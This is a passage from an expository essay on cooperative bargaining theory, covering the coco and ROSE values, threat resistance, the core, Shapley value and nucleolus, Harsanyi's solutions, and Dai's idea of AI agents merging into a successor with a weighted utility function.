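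The coco value applies only to agents whose utility is proportional to money, so it excludes B, whose utility is a square root. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies the decomposition to bargaining solutions and shows that Nash's solution is the only scale-invariant one that satisfies an axiom based on it. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman define a value for any number of players that also accounts for their ability to threaten one another.

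### Do more options ever hurt?

For games without private information, Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. The agents must achieve the largest joint payoff. Adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs must add the same constant to what it gets. An agent whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome must not get less than the other. Adding an option that duplicates a mixture of existing ones must change nothing. An extra option must never make its owner worse off, an axiom called monotonicity in actions.

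This last axiom lets an agent gain from threats. Suppose B had only the harmful option, and A had a button that would give A and B (−7.5, 87.5) instead. B is 95 ahead of A in both outcomes, so the axioms on constants and on higher payoffs require a deal that keeps B at least 95 ahead. The joint payoff is 80, so B gets at least 87.5. If B then gets its other two options back, monotonicity means it still gets at least 87.5. Taking away A's button restores the original game. This can't help A, and since the joint payoff is still 80, it can't hurt B, so B must get at least 87.5 in the original game too.

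Diffractor objects to the step that gives B its other options. A might concede a lot to an agent that, through no fault of its own, could only do harm, but it doesn't follow that A should concede as much to an agent that could easily do something else. Diffractor's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If one car never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If that car is given a steering wheel, the opponent will demand that its driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes that driver worse off.

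Kalai and Kalai defend monotonicity with an example about two neighbours who share a lawn. The neighbour who waters it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither waters it, both get 0. It seems fair for one to water and the other to pay 2, which leaves each with 3. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other would water the lawn anyway, so the first could expect 5 without paying. But then each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value avoids this by still giving each of them 3.

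The neighbour who can still water could also make a commitment, by telling a gardener to water only if the other pays 4. Kalai and Kalai think an arbitrator has to balance such competing commitments. They add that the case for payment is weaker if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other just likes looking at it.

### Fallbacks that the agents would choose anyway

One way to discourage threats is to require each agent's fallback to be its best response to the other's, which makes the disagreement point an equilibrium. Diffractor suggests that agents start from such a point and split the gain equally. In our example, B's fallback would be its favourite option, so A would get 25 and B 55 whether or not the harmful option existed.

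Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. They are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. But there are usually many of them, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. In Chicken, for instance, the first driver swerves in one equilibrium and the second driver swerves in another, so the drivers would have to bargain over which one to use as the fallback before they could bargain over the deal.

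The rule is also very sensitive to small changes in preferences. If B valued the harmful option at 39, it would still fall back on its favourite, and A would get 25. At 41, B would fall back on the harmful option, and A would get −10.5. B therefore has a reason to value the harmful option slightly more, or to pretend that it does.

The rule can even penalise B for finding a better joint outcome. Suppose B discovers an option that gives A 60 and B 41. That option becomes B's fallback, and because it is also the best joint outcome, there is no gain left to split, so B's payoff falls from 55 to 41.

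### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another solution, the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. When B chooses and A can only pay, B gets what its favourite option is worth to it, and A gets the rest of the largest joint payoff. B's favourite is worth 40 and the largest joint payoff is 80, so each gets 40. To reach this split, A pays B $10 to take the jointly best option, plus perhaps a cent to break the tie. The harmful option doesn't affect the result because it changes neither the value of B's favourite nor the largest joint payoff.

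Diffractor wanted a rule that achieves the largest joint payoff, ignores duplicate options and gives each agent at least what it can guarantee alone. Small changes in payoffs should cause only small changes in the result. The most distinctive requirement is threat resistance, which means that the agreed payoffs must stay the same even if every agent gains the ability to destroy any other agent's utility without reducing its own utility or limiting its other actions.

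Diffractor's argument for the one-sided case uses five premises. The first four are the guarantee, the irrelevance of duplicates, the largest joint payoff and threat resistance. The fifth is that having more options never hurts B, the only agent with a choice to make.

1. Suppose B has only the jointly best option, (50, 30), and a button that gives both agents 40. A gets at least 40 whatever B does, and B can guarantee itself 40 by pressing the button. The largest joint payoff is 80, so each must get exactly 40.
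2. Let B also destroy any amount of either agent's utility. By threat resistance, each still gets 40.
3. Add B's favourite and the harmful option. B could already produce (10, 40) by pressing the button and destroying 30 of A's utility, and it could produce (−60, 35) in the same way. These options are duplicates, so nothing changes.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. B has lost options, so it gets at most 40. It can still choose its favourite, so it gets at least 40. The joint payoff is still 80, which leaves 40 for A.

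The argument's weak point is that it treats B's favourite option exactly like a threat. B likes that option for its own sake, but the third step counts it as a way of destroying 30 of A's utility, so A keeps the entire gain from the deal even if B has never had a harmful option. One commenter on the proposal made a similar complaint about a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, the baker gets a cent. If the baker asked for a contract before baking, it would cover the ingredients but add only a cent of profit.

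In games where both agents have choices, the ROSE value gives up monotonicity in actions. In the example of the neighbours with the lawn, it gives them equal shares of 3 while both sprinklers work. If one sprinkler breaks, the neighbour with the working sprinkler gets 1, the most they could get by acting alone, and the other gets 5. A neighbour can therefore gain 2 by breaking their own sprinkler, which is the incentive Kalai and Kalai wanted to avoid.

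### When both agents can act

For two agents who can both act, Diffractor averages the results of two "initiative games", one for each order of play. The agent with initiative commits to a strategy, assuming the other will respond selfishly. It then pays the other just enough to make it choose the response with the largest joint payoff. The other agent counters by proposing that they both switch to the best joint plan overall. It promises the first agent as much as that agent would have got under the original offer, and keeps the rest.

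In a game from Kalai and Kalai, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and if they go to the same place they share the customers equally. Without a deal, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 in total. The coco value divides this into $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2.

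When vendor 1 has initiative, it commits to the beach and pays vendor 2 $20 to go to the airport, where vendor 2 earns $80. Vendor 1 keeps $580 and vendor 2 ends up with $100. When vendor 2 has initiative, it commits to the beach and could keep $140 after paying vendor 1 $60 to go to the airport. Vendor 1 instead pays vendor 2 enough to go to the airport and still end up with $140, which leaves vendor 1 with $540. On average across the two cases, vendor 1 gets $560 and vendor 2 gets $120.

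Under the ROSE value, vendor 2 gets half as much as it would under the coco value, although going to the beach was no threat. Vendor 1 gains $300 if vendor 2 stays away from the beach, and vendor 2 loses only $20. The coco value splits the difference equally, while under the ROSE value vendor 2 is paid little more than the $20 it loses.

An agent with initiative extracts the joint payoff minus what the other agent could get by responding selfishly. Pressing a button that destroys the other agent's utility lowers both amounts equally, so it doesn't change how much the agent with initiative extracts.

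That reasoning fails for conditional threats, as Diffractor admits. Suppose A can make B's favourite option worthless to B without changing the jointly best option. When A has initiative, it no longer has to match the 40 that B's favourite was worth, so it can get 50. When B has initiative, B still gets 40. On average A gets 45 and B gets 35, so the threat raises A's average payoff by 5. Sabotaging the same option more severely would not raise it further. Under the coco value, the original threat would raise A's payoff by 20. Diffractor later described a possible replacement that would stop agents from gaining by conditional threats, but said that it needed much more work.

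### Threats without payments

The ROSE value can also be adapted to agents who can't pay each other. We choose a weight for B's utility, treat the weighted utilities as money and calculate the ROSE payoffs. The agents can't reach these payoffs for most weights, but for certain weights the payoffs are a point on their frontier. For the machine, a weight of 4/3 on B gives A a share of 5/9, or about 0.556.

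| Without a deal | A's share under Nash's solution | A's share under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| B corrupts A's data, leaving A at −0.3 | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| A rents time worth 0.3 | 0.767 | 0.689 |

In bargaining problems like this one, the ROSE value depends on the disagreement point only through each agent's aspiration, which is the most it could ask for before the other agent walks away. A's option to rent time lowers B's aspiration, so it raises A's share. B's threat to corrupt the data doesn't raise B's aspiration or share, because B could already ask for the whole machine. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, and the agents would then have to choose among them.

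Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, make a related distinction for groups that could break away. Their solution still maximises the product of agents' gains over their disagreement payoffs. What a group could get by leaving only sets a minimum that the deal must give the group to make it stay, and isn't subtracted from the group's payoffs before they are multiplied.

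### Would a rational agent carry out its threat?

Diffractor defends equilibrium fallbacks by arguing that a threatener chooses its fallback only because it expects the other agent to give in. If talks sometimes failed, the threatener would soon wish it had committed to something else.

A commenter on Diffractor's post replies with an argument from updateless and functional decision theory. Under these theories, an agent should choose the policy with the best overall results and follow it even when a particular step leaves the agent worse off. If A gives in to threats, a policy of carrying them out earns B 87.5. On this view, B should actually choose the harmful option when A refuses, so the coco value's disagreement point is realistic.

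But A can choose a policy too. If A always refuses, B's policy gets it only 35, less than the 55 it would get by splitting the gain from its favourite option. B does better than 55 by threatening only if A gives in more than about 38% of the time. Each agent does best if the other adapts to its policy, and neither theory, as the commenter uses it, explains which agent should adapt. If neither agent adapts, A ends up with −60. Agents may make this conflict less severe by refusing unfair demands only some of the time.

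The comments also include a proposal to base the disagreement point on what happens when talks actually fail. It assumes that some talks do fail, since otherwise there would be nothing to observe. Suppose B has carried out the harmful option in one failure out of five and chosen its favourite in the rest. The average disagreement point is (−4, 39), and an equal split of the gain gives B 61.5. Because of its record, B gets 6.5 more in every successful negotiation and loses an average of 1 per failure. B would therefore have a good reason to build a reputation for doing harm.

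Anyone predicting a deal has to count every threat, fair or unfair, that an agent has bound itself to carry out. An arbitrator can also consider how its rule will affect what agents do before arbitration. Under the coco value, agents have an incentive to acquire ways of hurting each other, while under the ROSE value they sometimes have an incentive to disable their own useful options. Which danger is greater depends on how easily the agents can do either, and on whether the arbitrator would notice.

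## How should gains be shared when groups can break away?

An agent that refuses a two-agent deal must work alone, but when there are three agents, any two can leave together and make their own deal. An agreement can therefore collapse even if every agent prefers it to working alone. Game theorists study this problem with coalitional games, which list the worth of every coalition, meaning the total its members could earn without the others. We write v(AB) for the worth of the coalition of A and B. The simplest theory assumes transferable utility, which means that a coalition's members can divide its worth among themselves in any way.

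### Agreements that no group would leave

The core is the set of divisions of the whole group's worth that give every coalition at least its own worth. If a coalition got less, its members could all do better by leaving.

The core can be empty. Suppose A, B and C compete for a prize of 1, and any two of them can secure it without the third. In a core division, each pair must get at least 1. Adding these three conditions counts each agent's share twice, so the shares must total at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. Whatever deal the agents make, some pair can improve on it. If A and B split the prize evenly, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A can then offer C 0.5, and so on.

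Now suppose A has a dataset, and B and C each have a computing cluster. A and either cluster owner can earn 60 together, the second cluster adds nothing, and nobody earns anything without both data and a cluster. The core contains only one division, in which A gets all 60. If C got anything, A and B could do better by leaving and sharing the full 60, and A and C could do the same if B got anything. For example, if B asked A for 5 for the use of its cluster, C could offer its own for 4.

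This competition makes the core very sensitive to supply. If C disappeared, every division of the 60 between A and B would be in the core. Now suppose there are 1,000 datasets and 1,001 clusters, and each matched pair earns 60. The dataset owners get everything. If two clusters then broke down, the owners of the remaining 999 clusters would get everything.

B and C could avoid undercutting each other by binding themselves to deal with A only as a pair. A would then need their consent to earn anything, so the three would have to bargain over the 60. The core doesn't account for this, because it depends only on what each coalition can earn, and B and C can earn nothing without A.

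### Credit for contributions

In 1953, Shapley proposed dividing the total according to what each agent contributes. If the agents join a coalition one at a time, each agent's contribution is the amount by which it raises the coalition's worth. Each agent receives its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all possible joining orders.

In the data example, A adds 60 unless it arrives first, so its Shapley value is two thirds of 60, or 40. B adds 60 only if it arrives after A and before C, which happens in one of the six orders, so B gets 10. C gets 10 for the same reason. In the contest for the prize, the second agent to arrive always adds 1, so each agent gets 1/3.

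For n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is the sum, over all coalitions S that contain i, of

(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which i arrives immediately after the other members of S.

Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives three axioms that only this formula satisfies. Efficiency requires that if the agents outside a group T never affect any coalition's worth, the members of T share exactly v(T), the worth of T. An agent that never adds anything therefore gets nothing, because adding it to T doesn't change the total. Symmetry requires that relabelling the agents only relabels their payoffs. Linearity requires that if two games are combined by adding each coalition's worth in one to its worth in the other, each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two games.

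These axioms leave only one rule because every coalitional game can be built by adding and subtracting games in which a coalition earns a fixed amount if it includes certain required agents and nothing otherwise. In each of these games, by efficiency and symmetry, the required agents share the amount equally and the others get nothing. For the data example, we add a game in which coalitions earn 60 if they include A and B to one in which they earn 60 if they include A and C. All three agents together would then earn 120 instead of 60, so we subtract a game in which only the full group earns 60. Linearity then gives A 30 + 30 − 20 = 40, and gives B and C 30 − 20 = 10 each.

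An arbitrator can use the Shapley value to credit agents for their contributions. It makes sense to give B some credit, because its cluster would have been essential if C's hadn't existed. But a division based on credit may not be stable. The Shapley value gives A and B 50 between them, and they could earn 60 by dropping C. If agents are free to leave, the core is a better guide to which agreements will last. If they have bound themselves to stay, the Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide the total. Even then, B and C would have a reason to merge before the division, since a single agent with both clusters would get 30, rather than the 20 they get in total as separate agents.

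### When a fair division is also stable

Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found the condition for a non-empty core in the 1960s. Their condition uses schedules in which each agent divides its time among several coalitions, and a coalition that works half the time earns half its worth. A game is balanced if no such schedule earns more than the whole group's worth. The core is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced. In the contest for the prize, each pair could work half the time and the three pairs would earn 1.5 in total, so the game isn't balanced.

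One half of the proof shows that no schedule can earn more than the total the agents receive in a core division, because every coalition gets at least its worth. The other half uses a theorem from linear programming to show that the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the most any schedule could earn.

A game is superadditive if separate coalitions never lose by merging. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) points out that a superadditive game with three agents has a non-empty core if and only if the worths of the three pairs add up to no more than twice the worth of the whole group. The data example only just meets this condition, since both amounts are 120. If B and C could earn even 1 by renting out their clusters together, the core would be empty.

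The data example is superadditive and has a non-empty core, but its Shapley value lies outside the core. The Shapley value is always in the core when the game is convex, meaning that an agent's contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. If agents in a convex game join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what it adds on joining, then each member of a coalition gets at least what it would have added had only that coalition's earlier members been there. Those minimum amounts add up to the coalition's worth, so every coalition receives at least its worth. The Shapley value averages these payments over all orders, so the same is true of it.

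Games among agents with complementary resources are often convex. Substitutes such as the two clusters break convexity, because B adds 60 when it joins A alone but nothing when it joins A and C.

The Shapley value can be in the core even when a game isn't convex. In an example from Dehez and Pacini, three agents earn 25, 15 and 20 alone. The first and second earn 40 together, the first and third earn 69, and the second and third earn 66. The core is non-empty if all three together earn at least 91, and it contains the Shapley value if they earn at least 97, but the game is convex only if they earn at least 115. If all the possible worths of the pairs are equally likely, the Shapley value is in the core in 64% of superadditive three-agent games with a non-empty core, while only 30% of those games are convex. Real games may not follow that distribution, so the Shapley value could be stable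 more or less often in practice.

When the core is empty, agents may want the division that gives coalitions the least reason to leave. A coalition's excess is its worth minus what its members get. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. If the core is non-empty, the nucleolus is in it, so in the data example it gives A all 60.

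If B and C can earn 1 together, the core is empty but the nucleolus hardly changes. A gets 59⅓, and B and C get ⅓ each. Any pair could gain only ⅓ by leaving, so even a small loss from leaving would hold the agreement together. In the contest for the prize, the nucleolus gives each agent ⅓, and a pair could also gain ⅓ by leaving. That is a third of the whole prize, so only a large loss would deter a pair from leaving.

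### What would the outsiders do?

A coalition's worth often depends on how the outsiders react when it leaves. Suppose three agents sell computing time that costs them nothing to supply, at a price of 12 minus the total hours sold. If they limit supply together, they earn 36, or 12 each. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the two sides compete and each side earns 16. If the other two also split up, each agent earns 9. The other two could even flood the market so that the agent that left earns nothing.

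A single agent's worth could therefore be 16, 9 or 0. If it is 16, the core is empty because the agents would need 48 between them. If it is 9 or 0, an equal split is in the core. Whether the agreement is stable depends on what each agent expects the others to do after it leaves, which the list of worths does not include.

The coco value for many agents deals with this by setting each coalition against all the agents outside it. The two sides play a zero-sum game over the difference between their payoffs, as in the two-agent version, and the result determines the coalition's worth. Each agent then gets its Shapley value. In the data example, A, B and C again get 40, 10 and 10. If C could also destroy 30 of A's payoff without losing anything itself, A would get 25, B 10 and C 25. C gains half the damage it could do, so agents still have an incentive to acquire threats.

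Diffractor tried to extend the ROSE value in the same way and found that an agent could end up with less than it could guarantee alone. In the example, nine housemates live with a bomb that counts as a player. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, and the housemates would gladly give up 1 to prevent an explosion. Whichever team the bomb joins has to bear that loss, so the bomb's contribution is −1 unless it joins first or last. Its Shapley payoff is therefore −0.8. It could get 0 by exploding, so it would reject the deal.

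Diffractor's revised version ranks the agents in a random order of initiative and calculates how much each can extract given its rank, instead of first assigning a worth to each coalition. Averaging these amounts over all orders guarantees every agent at least what it could secure alone. Diffractor couldn't prove that a corresponding solution always exists when agents can't pay each other.

### Sharing without payments

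When agents cannot pay one another, a coalition has a set of utility combinations its members can achieve, rather than a single total to divide. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (2010) shows that the usual description of what coalitions can achieve may then be inadequate, even in standard economies where agents trade goods. They propose a bargaining procedure that works from the original game and, like Nash's 1953 model, lets agents commit to threats.

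In 1963, Harsanyi published a solution for many agents who can't pay each other. Diffractor later arrived at the same solution by extending the coco value to such agents, using the same method as the ROSE value. The slope of the Pareto frontier at any point gives exchange rates between the agents' utilities. The point is a solution if the coco payoffs, calculated as though agents could pay each other in utility at those rates, equal the utilities they get at that point, so that no agent would owe another a payment.

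We can apply this method to the machine that A and B divided in the earlier sections, where A's share was x. At x = 0.75, one unit of A's utility exchanges for one unit of B's. Their utilities add up to 1.25, so an equal split would give each of them 0.625. They can't reach that point, because when A has 0.625, B can have only 0.612. At x = 2/3, the calculation gives A 0.667 and B 0.577, which are the utilities they already have at that division. This is Nash's solution, which the method always gives when two agents bargain from a fixed disagreement point.

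With more agents, every coalition must use the same rates of exchange. Each coalition also has a plan for conflict with outsiders that maximises its members' converted payoffs minus the outsiders'. The members divide what they would get in such a conflict according to the Shapley value.

In Harsanyi's description of the division, each coalition gives all its members the same dividend, measured at the common rates of exchange, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its dividends from every coalition it belongs to. In the data example, the coalition of A and B and the coalition of A and C each give both their members 30, and the full group gives everyone −20. We added these amounts to find the Shapley value.

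Harsanyi proved that a solution exists if utilities are bounded, the frontier has no corners and a technical condition holds. With three or more agents, there may be more than one solution, and he suggested that the agents then bargain again over which to use. Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, found axioms that only Harsanyi's solution satisfies. They look identical to Robert Aumann's axioms for Shapley's extension of his own value to games without payments. The solutions differ because Harsanyi's specifies payoffs within every coalition, while Shapley's specifies them only within the full group.

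*A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values* (Hart, 2004) compares these two solutions with a third, Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen's consistent value. A standard example, the banker game, shows how they differ. Player A can earn 100 with player B's help, but has to give up 4 for every 1 that reaches B. Player C, the banker, can transfer payments without loss. The other pairs earn nothing.

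| Solution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's extension | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Harsanyi | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Consistent value | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

In the full group, agents can exchange utility one for one. Shapley's extension uses this rate to value the coalition of A and B at 100, as if A could pay B without loss, so C seems to add nothing. Harsanyi's solution requires A and B to gain equally in their own coalition, which can be at most 20 each without C. C's arrival adds 60, which the three share equally. The consistent value averages what each agent could take on arrival, across the possible orders of arrival, if earlier arrivals kept what they had. For instance, when A arrives first and B second, B can take only 25, which leaves 75 for C.

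Shapley's extension is hard to accept here because A and B can reach (50, 50) only with C's help. The choice between the other two is less clear. Harsanyi's solution treats A and B alike because they need each other, while the consistent value gives B less because transferring utility to B is inefficient.

### From procedure to payoff

In *Bargaining and value* (1996), Hart and Mas-Colell give a bargaining procedure that supports the consistent value. As Vidal-Puga (2003) describes it, the agents pick a proposer at random, who suggests payoffs for everyone. If all the others accept, the game ends. If anyone refuses, the agents start again with probability δ. Otherwise, the proposer drops out and the rest continue.

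In the data example, the proposer offers each of the others only what it could expect by refusing. When A proposes, B and C get 10δ each, since neither can earn anything if A drops out. When B proposes, it offers A 40δ + 30(1 − δ) and C 10δ + 30(1 − δ), because A and C would split 60 equally if B dropped out. B keeps 10δ. C's proposal is the same with B and C swapped. Averaged over the three possible proposers, the payoffs are 40 for A and 10 each for B and C, which is the Shapley value. As δ approaches 1, the payoffs under each proposal approach these averages.

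The procedure always leads to the Shapley value when agents can pay each other, and to Nash's solution when only the full group can achieve anything. In the general case it leads to the consistent value, not Harsanyi's solution. *Bargaining and value* also shows that the same is true of any variation within a certain class that produces the Shapley value when agents can pay each other.

A and B cannot make a deal that excludes C, because every proposal needs the consent of everyone still in the bargaining. The procedure can therefore lead to a division outside the core. Vidal-Puga extends it to agents already organised in blocs. When agents can pay each other, the result is the Owen value, which counts only the orders of arrival that keep each bloc together. If B and C formed a bloc, each would get 15 instead of 10.

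*Coalitional Bargaining Games with Random Proposers* examines whether the full group forms instead of assuming that it does. If the agents have symmetric positions and the core is non-empty, everyone joins in the only symmetric equilibrium of the kind the paper studies, whatever the discount factor. The contest for the prize has an empty core. A proposer who can choose its partners needs only one there, and it offers that partner δ/3, the discounted value of waiting. When the agents are very patient, the proposer gets about 2/3, its partner gets about 1/3 and the third agent gets nothing. Before the proposer is drawn, each agent's expected payoff is 1/3, the same as its Shapley value, but every deal excludes one agent.

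### Too many coalitions to check

Thirty agents can form more than a billion coalitions, and each additional agent doubles the number. Listing every coalition's worth soon becomes impractical unless the game has a structure that allows a shorter description. For example, if a coalition's worth is the sum of what each pair of its members produces, a game with 30 agents can be described with just 435 numbers, one for each pair. Each agent's Shapley value is then half the total for the pairs it belongs to.

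Sampling also works well for the Shapley value. If we draw 10,000 random orders and average an agent's contributions, the standard error is at most half a percent of the range of those contributions, however many agents there are. We still have to find the worth of each coalition that comes up. Sampling is much less useful for checking whether a division is in the core. A single coalition with a reason to leave is enough to break the agreement, and a sample of 10,000 coalitions out of a billion would probably miss it.

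## Can agents merge their values into one goal?

A coalition can leave an agreement only while its members still act for themselves. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) suggested that AI agents might prefer to merge and stop acting for themselves. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge instead, they avoid some of these problems, but their managers and staff still pursue their own interests.

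AI agents might avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transferring all their information and assets to it. Each agent would need to check the new AI only once, during its construction. If A and B did this, nobody would have to make A hand over the machine at noon, because the new AI would give the morning's jobs no more than their agreed weight.

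Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single AI. Agents that couldn't combine could instead rewrite themselves to pursue the same merged goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone complied. That process might stop when two blocs remained, since no third party would be left to check.

### Harsanyi's theorem

On the plot of A's and B's utilities, every efficient deal maximises some weighted sum of the two. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves the same for a machine that two parties build together, provided that they share the same beliefs and the machine can choose among policies by drawing a random number at the start. The machine's policy then maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with non-negative weights, if and only if no other policy is better for both of them.

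This result would allow different weights for every problem the agents face. A merged agent has one goal for all of them, and the argument for giving it a single fixed set of weights goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, states the theorem for a finite list of outcomes, with three conditions:

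1. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the assumptions of expected utility theory.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. Whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function U is a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₘuₘ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove it for two people who receive fruit, and their argument works equally well for computing jobs. Suppose A and B each have one job, worth 1 to its owner if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. In one lottery, a coin decides whose job runs. In another, a coin decides whether both jobs run or neither does. Each agent has a half chance of seeing its job run in both lotteries, so both agents are indifferent, and the group must be too. If the group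 assigns 0 to the outcome where neither job runs, then

U(both run) = U(only A's runs) + U(only B's runs).

Suppose that only part of A's job runs, and that A values this as much as a chance a of the whole job. If B's job stays off either way, both agents are indifferent between the partial job and that chance. The group must be indifferent too, so it values the partial job at a times U(only A's runs). The same holds for B, with a chance b. By the coin argument, the group then values running both partial jobs at a × U(only A's runs) + b × U(only B's runs). The weights on a and b are therefore the values the group places on running each job alone.

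Hänni's general proof treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the group's list were not a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' lists, part of it would be perpendicular to all of theirs and to the constant list. Starting from a lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely, the proof shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction of that perpendicular part. The probabilities still add up to 1, and no member's expected utility changes. But the group's expected utility rises, which contradicts the third condition, so the group's list must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' lists.

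The third condition allows negative weights, so even a group that wanted the exact opposite of what its members wanted would satisfy it. To rule this out, we can require the group to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its members do. The weights can then all be zero or more. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) say that Harsanyi's own proof was faulty, and they supply a different one. The theorem holds when everyone uses the same probabilities, but Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that it does not extend well to agents with their own subjective probabilities.

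### The weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how large the weights should be. Suppose A and B want their successor to choose Nash's division of the machine, x = 2/3. They can weight their utilities by the factors used to rescale them in the proof of Nash's theorem, 3/2 for A and √3 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are 0.46 and 0.54. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses the same rescaling for any number of agents, weighting each agent's utility by one divided by the agent's gain.

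But to find these weights, the agents first have to know what they would have agreed on without merging. The table gives the weights that reproduce several of the earlier deals.

| Deal that the successor reproduces | A's share | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Nash, if B can corrupt A's data | 0.567 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
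| Nash, if A can rent time worth 0.3 | 0.767 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

To choose the weights, the agents have to bargain again, with the same fallbacks and threats. Small changes in the weights also make a large difference. For example, A's share changes by a fifth of the machine when the weight moves from 0.43 to 0.51.

A merger makes the bargain harder in one respect, because the weights must also apply to decisions the agents haven't yet faced. Suppose A and B agree on weights of 0.46 and 0.54, and their successor later has to assign a series of time slots that can't be split. Each slot is worth 1 to the agent whose job runs in it. The successor gives every slot to B because B's weight is higher. A would never have accepted that in a separate negotiation over the slots.

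### One prize and two claimants

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind against Harsanyi. A group has one indivisible good and two members, A and B, with equal claims to it. Giving it to A is as good as giving it to B, but many people would say that tossing a coin is better than either, because it gives both a chance.

Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because it lets us replace any prospect in a lottery with an equally good one. (Decision theorists call this assumption independence, but it differs from Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.) If we replace "B gets the good" with the equally good "A gets the good", A gets it however the coin lands. So the original toss can't be better than giving the good to A for certain.

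Dai soon found the same difficulty in the merger proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. They can't both succeed, and a ruinous war could make both fail. Suppose that by working together they could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.9 or the staple goal with probability 0.8. A successor that weighted the two utilities equally would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge.

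With weights of 0.47 on paperclips and 0.53 on staples, the successor would be indifferent between the two goals. It would be willing to toss a coin but would have no reason to insist on one, and even a slight change in its estimate of either probability would make it choose one goal outright. Dai inferred that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational successor but agree to merge into one that violates expected utility theory, so we shouldn't assume that advanced AIs will obey that theory.

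The example doesn't quite establish this. The two AIs could toss a coin they both trust, and then build either a pure paperclip maximiser or a pure staple maximiser. Before the toss, the paperclip AI would expect 0.45 and the staple AI 0.4, and the successor would obey expected utility theory from its first moment. Critch's machine does something similar when it draws its random number once and follows the chosen policy from then on. But the agents can't write their whole agreement as a list of weights, because the weights don't include the toss.

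Harsanyi rejected Diamond's objection. In the 1970s he argued that people who choose for society must follow the same principles of rational choice as individuals. On this view the coin toss has no value of its own, because one member gets the good and the other does not, whichever way the coin lands.

Another way to defend expected utility is to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "A gets the good after a fair toss" and "A gets the good by decree" count as different outcomes with different utilities. This removes the contradiction, but if we may add any detail of an outcome's history to its description, the assumption rules out almost nothing.

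### Multiplying instead of adding

Garrabrant prefers to combine utilities by multiplying them, which is called geometric aggregation. This amounts to a weighted Nash rule in which each member's weight serves as its bargaining power.

Garrabrant first argues for the product rule because it is scale-invariant, so it doesn't need a unit for each person's utility function. Maximising the sum of utilities requires these units and a weight for each person, while maximising the lowest utility requires the units and a zero point for each function. Garrabrant thinks we have some hope of finding the weights and zero points, but not the units, and the sum and lowest-utility rules are both very sensitive to the units. The sum rule would give nearly everything to a Cookie Monster who gets enormous utility from every cookie, and the lowest-utility rule would give nearly everything to an Oscar the Grouch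 whose utility can barely rise above zero.

Maximizing the product also produces a compromise when the agents have unequal weights. Suppose two agents divide a resource and each gets utility equal to its share. With weights of 0.46 and 0.54, maximizing the product gives them 46% and 54% of the resource, while maximizing the sum gives all of it to the agent with the larger weight.

When two agents want one indivisible slot, maximising the product of their expected utilities favours Diamond's coin toss. Giving the slot to A scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a fair toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The post *unpacking geometric rationality* explains that the toss scores higher because the group first takes each agent's expected utility over the lottery and then multiplies the results.

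But after the coin has landed in A's favour, handing over the slot scores 0 again, while another toss scores 0.25. A group that recalculates will therefore keep tossing the coin and never run a job.

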